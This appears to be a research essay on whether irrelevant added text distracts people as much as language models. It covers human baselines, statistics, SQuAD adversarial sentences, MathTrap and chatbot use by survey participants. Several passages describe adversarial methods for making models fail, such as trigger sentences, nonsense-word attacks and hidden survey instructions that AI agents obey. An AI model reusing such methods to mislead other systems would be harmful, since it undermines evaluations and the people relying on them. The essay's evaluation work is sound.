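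Lawson and colleagues considered whether people assumed the experimenter had chosen the numbers for a reason. In their second study, 602 people picked the three prices from menus before they saw the problem. The unneeded sum was even more common here, at 53% with easy prices and 68% with harder ones. Only 37% and 17%, respectively, answered correctly. This makes it less likely that people were reading a purpose into the particular numbers. But seeing all three of their chosen prices in the problem could itself suggest that all three matter, and the researchers still wrote the sentences about water and gum.

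Most people who answered correctly said they had not added anything (89% with easy prices and 88% with harder ones). Only about 10% said they had done the sum and then rejected it. Such self-reports are not very reliable, but they suggest that most people either understood the problem from the start or did not correct their mistake.

People also make mistakes when the distracting details are letters instead of numbers. In one problem, Joey buys chips with a C on the front. The problem also mentions a box of mints with an A and a chocolate bar with a T. Asked what Joey sees when he looks down, 34% of 203 people answered "cat" and 41% correctly answered "c". People were much less likely to combine the letters when they didn't form a word. Only 3% gave the combined answer after the researchers changed the order to spell "cta".

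Lawson and colleagues expect most problems not to show this effect of harder numbers. They tried nine further problems, and harder numbers led to more unneeded calculation in seven of them, but only three showed a statistically significant effect on both correct and tempting answers. The effect also reverses when the sum becomes very unpleasant, perhaps because people then look at the question again. The participants were online workers who earned between $0.18 and $0.31 for the task. The researchers doubt that higher pay would necessarily help, since people might just put more effort into the wrong sum.

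Irrelevant numbers did far less harm in *When Does the Story Matter?* (Di Lonardo Burr, Turner and colleagues, 2021). The researchers were trying to repeat a 2010 finding by Mattarella-Micke and Beilock. In one of the original problems, an architect called Alexis picks up 16 sketches and takes a lift up 7 floors of 9 feet each, and the solver has to work out how far she travels. The answer is 63 feet, and the 16 is included because it equals 7 + 9 and might interfere with the multiplication. The original experiments, with 38 and 21 people, found about 5% more multiplication errors in the critical condition.

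Di Lonardo Burr and colleagues found no such effect in 205 Canadian undergraduates. Their second study, with 359 students, compared an irrelevant number with a vague word. For example, a model about to be photographed put nail polish on "5 fingers" or on "some fingers", and the question was about her working hours. Students made errors on 5.4% of multiplication problems with the number and 4.6% with the word, a difference of 0.8 percentage points, or a relative error increase of 1.17. The difference was just significant on a conventional test (p = 0.04), but a second analysis, which weighed the evidence for an effect against the evidence for none, favoured no effect.

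This study may understate the harm to people in general. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than half of the problems, which removed 64 of the 425 students who started the second study. This is a sensible way to exclude people who were not trying, but it may also exclude those whom extra numbers confuse most.

Both experiments gave adults easy arithmetic with an irrelevant number, but one found errors in a quarter or more of answers while the other found hardly any effect. The most likely reason is that Joey's extra prices fit a question that asks for an amount of money, and adding them produces a believable total, whereas fingers do not fit a question about hours. The students also had a real calculation to do, while Joey's problem has nothing to calculate unless one uses the irrelevant prices. The difference resembles what Shi and colleagues found in models, where on-topic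 sentences did more harm than off-topic ones.

### Interesting facts and useless ones

Education researchers use the term "seductive details" for interesting but irrelevant material in a lesson, such as an entertaining story about lightning strikes in a text on how lightning forms. *Keep It Coherent*, a meta-analysis of several dozen papers (Sundararajan and Adesope, 2020), found that such details reduced learning by about a third of a standard deviation on average. A drop of that size would move a student from the middle of the class to roughly the 37th percentile.

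Most of that research measures what people have learned from a lesson, not whether they can answer the question in front of them. An amusing detail might weaken a student's memory of the main text without affecting their ability to solve a problem printed on the same page.

Scheiter, Gerjets and Heise (2014), in *Distraction during learning with hypermedia*, came closer to a problem-solving test. In their first experiment, 66 German university students solved three probability problems using worked examples on linked pages. For half of the students, the examples also had links to irrelevant pages about attractiveness and choosing a partner. The researchers made some problems harder by using larger numbers and odd situations, such as horses choosing knights. In a second experiment, with 68 students, some knew from the start that they would have to answer questions about attractiveness after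 the probability problems. The others had no second task, and their links led to definitions of legal terms. The table gives the average scores.

| Experiment | Easy, control | Easy, with distraction | Difficult, control | Difficult, with distraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: interesting pages available | 75.2% | 74.7% | 60.7% | 62.1% |
| 2: a later task on those pages | 77.8% | 60.8% | 61.7% | 59.9% |

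The interesting pages alone made almost no difference. But only 16 of the 34 students who could open them did, and the rest just saw a link. Each group had 16 or 17 students with widely varying scores, so the half-point drop on easy problems is uncertain by roughly 13 points in either direction, and the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

In the second experiment, scores on easy problems fell by 17 points. Scheiter and colleagues attribute the drop to the unfinished second task, which they think took up part of the students' attention. Difficult problems seem to have protected students from this distraction, perhaps because they demanded more effort. The two groups' extra pages also differed in how interesting they were, so the second task is not the only possible cause, though the first experiment suggests that interest alone has little effect. A fact about cats gives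 the reader nothing to do later, so it resembles the first experiment more than the second.

Irrelevant facts can affect a judgement even when they are uninteresting. In *The Dilution Effect* (1981), Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley asked people to make predictions about others from informative facts, either alone or mixed with useless ones. The useless facts made the predictions less extreme. In an invented example, someone who hears that a tenant missed ten of his last twelve rent payments will expect him to miss the next, but may be less confident if they also hear that he is left-handed and owns a bicycle.

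This is probably the best evidence that irrelevant facts can influence adults. However, a prediction can shift slightly, whereas someone who becomes a little less sure that the answer to a mathematics problem is 7/128 will still write 7/128.

### Competing explanations

One explanation is that irrelevant details take up working memory, the limited capacity to hold information in mind while using it, until the reader discards them. If so, people with less working memory should be harmed more by irrelevant details, but the evidence for that is weak. Hickendorff found that pupils with better working memory solved more problems of every kind, but their advantage was no greater when a problem contained an irrelevant number. Mattarella-Micke and Beilock did find more harm in people with less working memory in their experiment with 21 participants, but a larger set of studies by Jarosz and Jaeger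 in 2019 found no consistent pattern. A single extra number may take up too little working memory to matter. Working memory is more likely to explain the harm from long or numerous distractors, or from a second task like the one Scheiter and colleagues used.

The second candidate is a failure to inhibit, in which the reader does not stop a strong habitual response in time. This fits the mindless math results fairly well, because the people who added Joey's prices had enough capacity to do an unnecessary sum, and their mistake was starting it. In *Inhibition Is Key*, Jaffe (2024) tested a version of this idea on 105 undergraduates, who did significantly worse on word problems that conflicted with their usual associations between words, numbers and operations. Such problems can be harder for other reasons, though, so the result does not by itself show that inhibition failed.

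Roth and colleagues looked for signs of the habit in people who had overcome it. They tracked participants' eyes and analysed only the unsolvable problems that people had correctly called unsolvable. If these people had ignored the numbers, the difficulty of the unneeded calculation should not have affected how long they looked at them. But they looked slightly longer when a subtraction would have been difficult, and for much less time when an addition would have been. The researchers had predicted longer looks in both cases. The results suggest that people take in irrelevant numbers even when they answer correctly, but they don't show clearly that people begin the calculation.

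According to the third explanation, readers use extra information because speakers normally have a reason to mention it. The philosopher Paul Grice described cooperative conversation as one in which people expect each other to say only what is relevant. On this account, a pupil who tries to use the number of countries in a cycling race assumes that whoever wrote the problem included the number for a reason. In their experiment, Scheiter and colleagues told students that all the available information might in principle help with the problems. The dilution effect may have a similar cause, since people could reasonably wonder why an experimenter would tell them useless facts about a stranger.

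Warning people could help distinguish these explanations. If people use irrelevant facts because they trust the speaker, telling them that some facts are irrelevant should remove most of the effect. If they cannot suppress a habit or hold enough in mind, a warning should help less. In the experiment by Roth and colleagues, people still made many errors after a warning, which is some evidence that trust is not the whole explanation. But that warning was about unsolvable problems, not irrelevant facts in solvable ones.

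Research on seductive details divides the possibilities differently. Scheiter and colleagues list four: the details may draw attention away from the main text, lead the reader to misinterpret it, break up its thread, or use mental resources that the task needs. They checked the first directly. On easy problems, students with a second task spent about 950 seconds on the relevant pages, against 1,469 seconds for those without one, but this difference did not statistically account for their lower scores. Distraction can apparently lower people's performance in ways that can't be seen from where they spend their time.

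### When the added text may be relevant after all

So far, "irrelevant" has meant whatever the researchers considered irrelevant. Ruth Byrne's *Suppressing Valid Inferences with Conditionals* (1989) shows how much results can depend on that judgment. In her experiment, participants read that if a woman has an essay to write, she will study late in the library, and that she has an essay to write. Of those who read only this, 96% concluded that she would study late in the library. Of those who also read that if the library stays open, she will study late in the library, only 38% drew the same conclusion.

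In standard logic, a conclusion that follows from two statements still follows when someone adds a third. If we score the experiment like a robustness test, with the logically valid conclusion as the correct answer, the distraction effect is 58 percentage points and the relative error increase is 15.5, which would be a very poor result for a language model.

But the people who hesitated were probably not distracted. The extra statement reminded them that the library might be closed, and nobody had said it was open. They read the first statement as most people would, as a claim about what normally happens, and then noticed a reason it might not happen this time. Extra text alone did not cause the drop. When Byrne instead added a second reason for going to the library, such as having a textbook to read, people accepted the conclusion as often as before.

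The same score can therefore mean that people reason badly or that they reason well from a different understanding of the text. A higher score is not always better, because a program that applied standard logic mechanically would get 100% and still conclude that someone will go to a closed library. The GSM-Symbolic problem about smaller-than-average kiwis raises the same difficulty to a lesser degree.

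### Which additions adults have faced

Researchers have tested adults more thoroughly on unneeded numbers than on the other three kinds of added material. How often these numbers misled people varied widely. Joey's prices misled between a quarter and two thirds of the people who saw them, depending on the numbers and the procedure, while the model's painted fingers misled almost nobody. Predicting how adults would do on GSM-IC would therefore require knowing how many of its sentences resemble each.

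Misleading hints resemble the suggested numbers in anchoring research, which pull people's estimates towards them. The experiments above offer only indirect evidence about misleading instructions and familiar forms. The words "in total" and "left" probably steered people towards the wrong operation, but nobody told the participants to add up every number, and the problems were not altered versions of famous puzzles.

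The human evidence fits off-topic trivia least well. The dilution effect involves judgements about people, and the research on seductive details mostly involves learning. Students in the hypermedia experiment solved mathematics problems, but half of them never opened the links to the trivia. Di Lonardo Burr and colleagues came closest by accident, because the "some fingers" version of their arithmetic problem included a sentence about nail polish that contained no number. The students made errors on only 4.6% of these multiplication problems, which suggests that the sentence did little harm. But every version of the problem had a sentence of this sort, so there is no error rate without one to compare with.

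None of these experiments directly tested the claim about the cat fact, because none gave adults the same mathematics problem with and without an unrelated fact. The low error rates with nail polish make it plausible that most adults would cope well with such a fact. The poor results on Joey's chips are only weak evidence against this, because researchers wrote that problem to tempt people into a wrong answer.

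## What a matched human baseline measures

To find out whether the cat fact distracts people less than models, a researcher needs four numbers: the accuracy of the model and of the people, each on the clean and altered versions of the same questions. These give a distraction effect, D, for each of them, and the gap between the two:

Gap = D(model) − D(people)

If a model's accuracy falls from 95% to 85% and people's accuracy falls from 90% to 87%, the gap between the two drops is 10 − 3 = 7 percentage points. A negative gap would mean that the added text lowered people's accuracy more than the model's.

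### Why people must also answer the clean questions

Testing people only on the altered questions would halve the cost, but it can't measure the gap between their scores on the clean and altered versions. Suppose people score 80% on the altered questions and a model scores 95.5%. The model seems more robust, but the people may just have found the questions hard. The added text made no difference to their score if they would also have scored 80% on the clean versions, but lowered it by ten points if they would have scored 90%.

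*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) gives an example of how misleading a single human score can be. In its test, HANS, the test-taker judges whether one sentence implies another. "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor", although the first sentence contains every word of the second. A test-taker who looked only for shared words would answer yes to every pair and be right on half of them.

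The 95 online workers in their analysis averaged 76%. They scored 75% on pairs where the shortcut works and 77% on pairs where it fails, so there was no sign that they relied on it. BERT, one of the best language models of the time, scored about 97% on the first kind of pair and 12% on the second. Overall, BERT was only about 21 points behind the workers, but its accuracy dropped by about 85 points when the shortcut failed, while theirs did not drop.

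HANS compares different sentence pairs, not two versions of one question, so it is not quite a matched baseline. Its averages may also hide particular sentences that mislead people. McCoy and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which some people who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" then answered that Jerry had played the violin.

The clean and altered scores must also come from comparable people. If one university class takes the clean test and another takes the altered one, a difference in their scores may reflect only a difference between the classes. Random assignment solves this by letting chance decide which version each person gets. Counterbalancing goes further by giving every person both clean and altered questions. In a ten-question test, half of the people get questions 1 to 5 clean and 6 to 10 altered, and the other half get the reverse. Every question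 then appears equally often in both versions, and nobody sees the same question twice.

*A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) recommends counterbalancing or randomizing the order of trials because earlier trials can affect later ones. Order matters a good deal for distractors, since someone who has read two stray remarks about animals will probably expect a third, whereas a model that gets each question in a new conversation has no access to the others. Researchers could report the human effect for the first altered question separately, or give the model all ten questions in one conversation.

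### The choice of scale can reverse the answer

Even with all four numbers, the ranking of people and models can reverse depending on how one compares them. The model's figures in this table are those Rajeev and colleagues reported for DeepSeek R1, and the human figures are invented.

| | Clean accuracy | Altered accuracy | Distraction effect (points) | Relative error increase | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
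| Model | 98.5% | 95.5% | 3 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| People | 90% | 80% | 10 | 2.0 | 2.25 |

People lose more than three times as many percentage points of accuracy as the model, but the model's error rate triples, from 1.5% to 4.5%, while theirs only doubles. The odds of an error are the error rate divided by the accuracy, and the odds ratio is the odds on altered questions divided by the odds on clean ones. The model's odds ratio is (4.5 ÷ 95.5) ÷ (1.5 ÷ 98.5), or about 3.1.

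The best measure depends on how distraction works. If a distractor is equally likely on every question to make a test-taker lose an answer they would otherwise have got right, the natural measure is the share of right answers lost, which is 3% for the model and 11% for the people. If a distractor instead multiplies each question's existing chance of error, the relative increase in errors is more natural.

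A third possibility is that a distractor makes every question harder by a fixed amount, in which case the odds ratio is the appropriate measure. Test-takers near the limit of their ability would then lose more points than those who find the questions easy. If the distractor had harmed people as much as it harmed the model, their accuracy would have fallen from 90% to about 74%. It fell only to 80%, so by this measure people were less distracted than the model. No one has established which of these descriptions fits people or models, and the answer may depend on whether the distractor is a stray remark or a misleading hint.

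Very easy questions make the problem worse through a ceiling effect. An adult who reads a remark about cats while working out 4 − 1 may lose their place and still answer 3. If everyone scores 100% on both versions, the measured distraction effect is zero, however much the remark disturbed them. Questions that are too hard also hide the effect, since someone who knows no probability will fail the coin problem with or without the remark. Response times can reveal some of the distraction that accuracy misses.

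A better solution is to choose questions on which people and the model have similar clean accuracy, well below 100%. If both start at 85%, the one that ends lower has lost more by every measure in the table. However, some of the correct answers used to choose the questions may be luck, as some were when Shi and colleagues picked problems that their model had already solved. Researchers should therefore use one set of answers to select the questions and a new set to measure the effect.

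The result does not depend on the scale if the model starts above the human score and ends below it. For example, a model that falls from 98% to 85% while people fall from 95% to 90% has lost more on any scale that rises with accuracy. In the table, the model's altered score is higher than the people's clean score, so the result does depend on the scale. More data would not settle who was more distracted if the four percentages stayed the same. Researchers can at least choose their scale before they see the results and publish all four accuracies, so that readers can calculate the losses on other scales.

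### How many people the test needs

Small error rates require large samples. For two separate groups of answers, a standard approximation for the number needed in each condition is

n = [1.96 √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the error rates on clean and altered questions and p is their average. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, counting false alarms in both directions. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. For a rise from 1.5% to 4.5%, n is about 506.

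The figure of 506 answers is correct only if the answers are independent. Ten answers from one person are not, because some people make more mistakes than others. The intraclass correlation measures how alike one person's answers are, from 0 if they are no more alike than answers from different people to 1 if they are identical. If it is 0.1 and each person gives ten answers, the number of answers needed is multiplied by 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. That makes about 960 answers, or 97 people, per condition.

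But people are unlikely to start with an error rate as low as 1.5%. If they start at 10%, how large the study must be depends on which of the model's results it uses for comparison, as this table shows.

| Rise in errors to detect | Independent answers per condition | People per condition, ten answers each |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% to 4.5% | 506 | 97 |
| 10% to 13% (same three points) | 1,774 | 338 |
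| 10% to 30% (same tripling) | 62 | 12 |

A dozen people per condition might be enough to detect a tripling of errors, though the approximation is crude for so small a sample. Detecting a loss of three points would take well over 600 people in total. So if a study with 20 people per condition found no significant distraction, that would be decent evidence against a tripling but almost no evidence against a three-point loss.

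These numbers are for detecting whether people are distracted at all. Measuring the gap between people and the model also requires a precise figure for the model, but model answers are easy to collect, so the main limit is the amount of human data. If distraction didn't lower people's scores at all, showing that it lowered them by less than three points would take a study about the size of the one in the middle row.

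A counterbalanced test needs fewer people because it compares each person with themselves. With five clean and five altered questions each, about 92 people in total would be enough to detect the rise from 1.5% to 4.5%, instead of 194. This assumes that people differ in how many mistakes they make but not in how much a distractor harms their performance. Adding people can't make up for having too few questions. If a thousand people answered the same ten problems, the result would be precise for those problems but might not hold for others.

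### Distractors chosen because models fail

The choice of distractors can bias the comparison in favour of people. For example, a pool of 100 irrelevant sentences might contain five that double a model's errors, a different five that double people's errors, and 90 that affect neither. People and the model are equally vulnerable to this pool. But a researcher who searches it for sentences that make the model fail will find the model's five, and people tested with those five will do as well as they do on questions without distractors.

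Real triggers may overlap more than this, but the search that produced the cat fact favours people in the same way, because it ran only against a model, DeepSeek V3. DeepSeek R1 had a little of the same advantage, since the search didn't target it either. But R1 is more likely than people to share V3's weak points, because it is much more closely related to V3.

Selection has also misled researchers in the opposite direction. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, describes a study in which Ullman and colleagues tested how small a piece of a photograph people could recognise. Below a certain size, human accuracy fell sharply, while that of vision programs declined gradually. Ullman and colleagues concluded that people recognise objects in a fundamentally different way from the programs, but they had chosen the pieces through experiments on people.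 When Funke and colleagues chose pieces through experiments on a program instead, the program's accuracy fell sharply too.

One remedy is to draw distractors at random from a large collection, such as sentences from an encyclopedia, without first testing them on people or models. This treats both equally, but it measures the harm done by an ordinary irrelevant sentence, which may be tiny for both. Random sampling will rarely turn up the most harmful sentences, which are the ones an adversarial test is meant to find.

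The other remedy is to search for distractors that mislead people as well, but that would be expensive. In the cat study's search, V3 could answer up to 32,360 altered problems (20 attempts at each of 1,618). Finding out whether a single sentence raises people's errors from 10% to 20% takes about 200 independent answers to questions with that sentence, so screening 50 sentences would take about 10,000 answers, plus some for the clean questions. Researchers would then need to retest the worst sentences on new people, because the sentence that looks worst of 50 usually ranks there partly by luck. Giving both sets of distractors to both people and models would show whether each group is vulnerable mainly to the distractors selected against it.

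A well-known image experiment suggests that such a search could be worthwhile. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, altered photographs so that vision models would mistake, for example, a cat for a dog or a spider for a snake. Many alterations that fool such models are too faint for people to see, but the researchers made theirs visible. They designed each one to fool ten models at once and had every model process the images through a simulation of the human eye's blurring. Thirty-eight people then saw the pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds each, followed by flashes of random patterns, and chose between two labels.

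People made more mistakes on the altered photographs than on the clean ones, including 29 of the 35 who sorted cats and dogs. To check whether the alterations just made the pictures harder to see, the researchers also added them upside down. The upside-down versions changed fewer than 1.5% of the answers from two other models, while the upright ones fooled those models between 57% and 89% of the time. People also made more errors with the upright versions than with the upside-down ones, although the difference was only borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05). In another condition, people had to choose between the two labels for a picture of something else, such as an aeroplane. They picked the label that the alteration was meant to suggest more often than chance.

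Elsayed and colleagues write that the alterations generally do not fool people who have as long as they like to look. Their evidence for this is weaker than for their main result. They invite readers to look at the pictures themselves, and they report an email survey of 13 participants about a picture of a spider that many people had mistaken for a snake.

The experiment shows how people can appear immune until someone designs an attack with them in mind and a test hard enough to detect its effect. The time limit lowered accuracy on clean pictures too, which removed the ceiling effect. In text, the equivalent of the upside-down control is a harmless sentence of the same length as the trigger. The experiment doesn't show that the cat fact would fool people in a hurry, because its alterations worked on edges and textures that people and vision models may both use, and no one has shown that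 language models and readers share anything similar for irrelevant sentences.

### Who takes the test, and under what conditions

A human score depends on many choices that researchers do not always report. Wei and colleagues drew on measurement theory and research on AI evaluation to recommend how to design, run and report human baselines. Their review used a checklist that condenses these recommendations, and other researchers can use it for their own baselines. Cowley and colleagues found limited information about how many people took parts of SuperGLUE, a language benchmark on which models have passed the human score, or how researchers had recruited them. They also describe a claim that a program beat humans at classifying images, which was based on a comparison with one person.

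Firestone explains why such details matter with a distinction from linguistics. Competence is what someone knows, and performance is what they do on a particular occasion. A native English speaker who says "swimmed" by mistake still knows the past tense of "swim". Similarly, a tired student who knows probability may get the coin problem wrong. Many errors by the old models that Shi and colleagues tested were also failures of performance, since the models answered nearly every problem correctly at least once in 20 attempts.

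Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons fairer: giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, and adapting the task to each. For word problems, researchers could restrict how much a model writes before it answers, or make people choose from the same list of answers as the model. A difference that remains after such changes is more likely to reflect what people and models are able to do. In his example from animal research, researchers taught a chimpanzee sign language because chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for English. The chimpanzee learned some signs but never mastered the grammar, which made a real difference in linguistic ability more plausible.

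Testing people and models under the same conditions can also make them seem more alike than they are. In one of the studies that Firestone describes, people picked labels from a short list for patterns that look meaningless but that vision programs confidently classify as familiar objects. People chose the same labels as the programs more often than chance would predict. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports experiments in which this kind of agreement depended on the choice of images and labels, and fell nearly to chance once the researchers controlled for such details. A multiple-choice version of the coin problem that included the model's wrong answer, 7/32, might likewise lead people to choose that answer more often than they would give it unprompted.

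The right test conditions depend on the claim. A company deciding whether a clerk or a model should process its invoices wants to know how each performs in practice, with any calculator or software they would have. A psychologist asking whether people and models handle irrelevant text in similar ways has more reason to equalise the conditions. A reasonable test of the claim that "humans ignore" the cat fact would use adults who solve the clean problems fairly often, since those who don't have little accuracy to lose.

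The choice of participants can matter more than any distractor. On HANS, three linguists who had not heard of the project scored 97%, 21 points above the online workers. The linguists alone would be a very demanding standard for a model, and a researcher who tested no people might assume an even higher one. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the word "anthropofabulation" for judging machines against an inflated idea of human ability. Cowley and colleagues advise against using members of the research team as participants. In a distractor study, team members would also know which sentences to ignore.

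Time and tools should also be matched. A reasoning model writes out its intermediate steps, so people should at least have paper. Models do not get tired, so human sessions should be short unless the study is meant to measure fatigue. Any warning about irrelevant sentences should go to both people and models. Even without a warning, people who regularly take online surveys may mistake a sudden remark about cats for an attention check and reread the question more carefully than usual.

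Pay affects how hard people try. The HANS workers received $2.00 for a task that took 17.6 minutes on average, or about $6.80 an hour, and careless workers received as much as careful ones. A bonus for each correct answer might raise human scores, but there seems to be little point in offering one to the model. In *Artificial effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) told 23 models that they would earn money for correct answers and found no detectable effect on accuracy.

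Whom researchers exclude can change the baseline as much as whom they recruit. McCoy and colleagues mixed ten easy controls into the 67 items that each worker judged. Five paired a sentence with itself, and five paired it with its plain negation. They excluded the 105 workers who got any control wrong and kept the other 95. The excluded workers averaged 4.2 seconds per item, compared with 8.9 for the rest, so many of them were probably not reading properly.

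The rule may also have removed some careful people. Someone who slips on 2% of easy items has an 18% chance of missing at least one of ten. The 76% describes the more attentive half of the people who took the test. If the rest had guessed and scored about 50%, the average for all 200 would have been about 62%. The 76% is closer to what people can do when they try, while the 62% is closer to what a researcher gets from a random worker on that platform.

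Excluding inattentive participants is riskier in a distractor study because lapses of attention are part of what the study measures. If researchers check attention after participants have seen the altered questions, the distractors may cause more people in that condition to fail the check or give up. Those who remain will be the hardest to distract, so the measured effect of distractors on people will be too small. Researchers can reduce this risk by checking everyone on clean items before assigning them to a condition, fixing the exclusion rule in advance, and reporting the results with and without the exclusions.

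Models need an equivalent rule for unfinished answers. Belotti and colleagues counted a response as wrong if it exceeded 2,048 tokens or took more than 120 seconds. Triggers can make responses much longer, so such a limit would count some slow but correct answers as errors. A time limit for people has the same effect, so the two limits should be similarly generous.

### Participants who use chatbots

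McCoy and colleagues could safely assume in 2019 that their workers were not asking a chatbot for the answers. Researchers who recruit people online can no longer assume this, and the problem is especially serious when the purpose is to compare people with chatbots. If a share c of the answers comes from a chatbot, the distraction effect that researchers measure is

D(measured) = (1 − c) × D(people) + c × D(chatbot).

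Suppose that people working alone would fall from 90% accuracy on the original questions to 80% on the altered ones, that a chatbot falls from 98.5% to 95.5%, and that participants take 30% of their answers to each version from the chatbot. Their measured scores are then about 92.6% and 84.7%, so people appear to lose 7.9 points instead of 10. If the chatbot is also the model under test, the measured gap between the human and model losses is 30% smaller than the true gap, whichever loses more. The bias is harder to predict if people use chatbots more for one version than the other, for instance because the altered questions are longer or more confusing.

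In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) measured how common fully automated participants are. They gave a survey with hidden tests to 211 people in person and to participants from seven online platforms. Some tests looked for unnatural typing or for answers that followed an instruction in transparent text, which software can read but people can't see. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed any of the five most effective tests. Online, the failure rate ranged from 6.0% on Prolific to 41.0% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which supplied the HANS workers.

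Some of those who failed may have been people, because people who paste text from elsewhere can fail too. The tests may also miss people who write most of their own answers but ask a chatbot for help with a few. That is probably the greater danger in a mathematics study, where a participant only needs help with the hard problems. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question, though some may have had innocent reasons. It also cites a study in which up to 24% of participants used a chatbot after being asked not to.

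People have a strong reason to cheat on word problems by using chatbots, which are good at them and cost almost nothing. The 23 models that Belotti and colleagues tested added three numbers correctly every time. In 97.6% of attempts, they found the two numbers in a grid that sum to ten, for a small fraction of what a human participant would earn. They averaged only 25.0% on small Sudoku puzzles and 27.2% at counting the zeros in a table. But newer versions were usually better than older ones, so researchers can't rely on such tasks to keep chatbots out for long.

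Ordinary attention checks don't solve the problem. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that researchers designed them to catch inattentive people, and that language models are good at following complicated instructions. Rilla and colleagues list other defences, such as blocking copy and paste or showing the questions as images, but many chatbots can read a screenshot. Hidden instructions meant to trap chatbots are also added text, so if researchers put one inside an altered question, a chatbot might answer incorrectly because of the instruction rather than the distractor. Researchers should put hidden instructions on a separate page.

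The most reliable option is to watch people take the test, either in a room without phones or over a video call. This costs more per person and usually means a less varied group, often students. But the counterbalanced design described above needs about 92 people to detect a rise in errors from 1.5% to 4.5%, few enough to fit in one lecture hall.

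## People and models given the same questions with text added

Six years before GSM-IC, Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested people and computer programs on questions with an added sentence. The questions came from SQuAD, which has more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, each answered by a phrase from the paragraph. The sixteen programs could do little more than pick out such a phrase, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the human scores remain more relevant.

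### A sentence that looks like the answer

In one example, a question about a paragraph on quarterbacks asks which of them was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII. The answer is John Elway. Jia and Liang added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the end of the paragraph, and a program that had answered correctly changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

They built such sentences in four steps:

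1. A program changed key words in the question so that it was about something else. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" became a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. The program picked a false answer to suit the type of the correct one, in this case "Central Park".
3. It joined the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
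4. Five online workers each corrected the statement, and three others removed versions that were ungrammatical or that conflicted with the correct answer.

This left up to five sentences for each question. Jia and Liang ran one test with a sentence picked at random and another that counted only the sentence with the worst result, for people as well as for programs. The table gives scores from 0 to 100, with partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one. The figure of 46.6 is the average of the programs' scores.

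| | People | Sixteen programs |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.6 | 75.4 |
| One random sentence | 89.2 | 46.6 |
| Worst of up to five sentences | 79.5 | 36.4 |
| Distraction effect, random sentence | 3.4 | 28.8 |
| Distraction effect, worst sentence | 13.1 | 39.0 |

Jia and Liang attribute most of the 13.1-point fall in people's scores to ordinary error. They count the worst of up to five results, which gives people several chances to make a mistake, as the three triggers did for models in the cat paper. If people's mistakes were independent, three attempts at the same clean question would lower the score from 92.6 to about 79.4 (0.926³), though real mistakes overlap more than independent ones would.

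The wrong answers support this explanation. When people got a question wrong that they had first answered correctly, their wrong answer came from the added sentence only 27.3% of the time, compared with 96.6% for the four main programs. Taking 27.3% of 13.1 points gives 3.6 points, which is close to the 3.4 points that people lost with a random sentence.

People lost three or four points, and Jia and Liang called them robust. Their shortfall from a perfect score grew from 7.4 to 10.8, a factor of about 1.5. That is roughly the corrected increase for DeepSeek R1 in the cat study, although nobody described that result as robustness. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the same ratio can seem reassuring for people and alarming for a model. With the worst added sentences, the shortfall grew slightly more for people (2.8 times) than for the programs (2.6 times), although the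 programs lost three times as many points.

This baseline is fairly well matched, because people answered both clean and altered versions, and the random sentences were not chosen by searching for ones that fooled a program. It still favours people in two ways. Jia and Liang designed the sentences around their belief that programs match words without understanding them, and workers removed sentences that a reader might take as an answer. Each human score is also a majority vote of three workers, so single readers would probably have scored lower on both versions.

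People were not tested on the most damaging attack, which added ten words of nonsense and lowered four models' average score from 75.7 to 6.7. Finding those words required querying the model under test too many times to repeat the process with human participants.

### Problems that no longer have an answer

Zhao, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Compositional Deficiency of Large Language Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared people and models on mathematics problems with a few words changed. Their test, MathTrap, uses what they call traps, which are changes that make a problem contradictory or otherwise impossible to solve as written. Some examples are:

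- Find the integer solution of x² + x = 3. (The solutions are not integers.)
- Natalia sold 48 clips in April and half as many in May. How many did she sell in April and June?
- An equilateral triangle has a perimeter of 30 cm and a height of 10 cm. What is its area? (With sides of 10 cm, the height would be about 8.7 cm.)

Contradictions like those in the equation and the triangle make up 62% of the traps. To pass, a model has to identify what is wrong with the problem.

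The human participants were 43 science and engineering undergraduates from top universities. Each answered one ordinary problem and one unrelated trap problem, without knowing that there might be a trap. The table compares their results with those of some of the models, all from 2024.

| | Original problems | Trap problems | Loss (points) | Relative error increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 97.6% | 83.8% | 13.8 | 6.8 |
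| o1-preview, web version | 87.5% | 67.7% | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| o1-preview, programmers' version | 88.3% | 38.1% | 50.2 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4 | 70.3% | 36.0% | 34.3 | 2.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.0% | 19.4% | 55.6 | 3.2 |

The students lost the fewest points but had the largest relative increase in errors. That increase deserves little weight because the students made only about one mistake on the original problems. Zhao and colleagues instead divided accuracy on the trap problems by accuracy on the originals, which gives 85.9% for the students, 77.4% for the web version of o1-preview and 43.1% for the API version. The gap between the two versions of the model was therefore much larger than the gap between the students and the web version.

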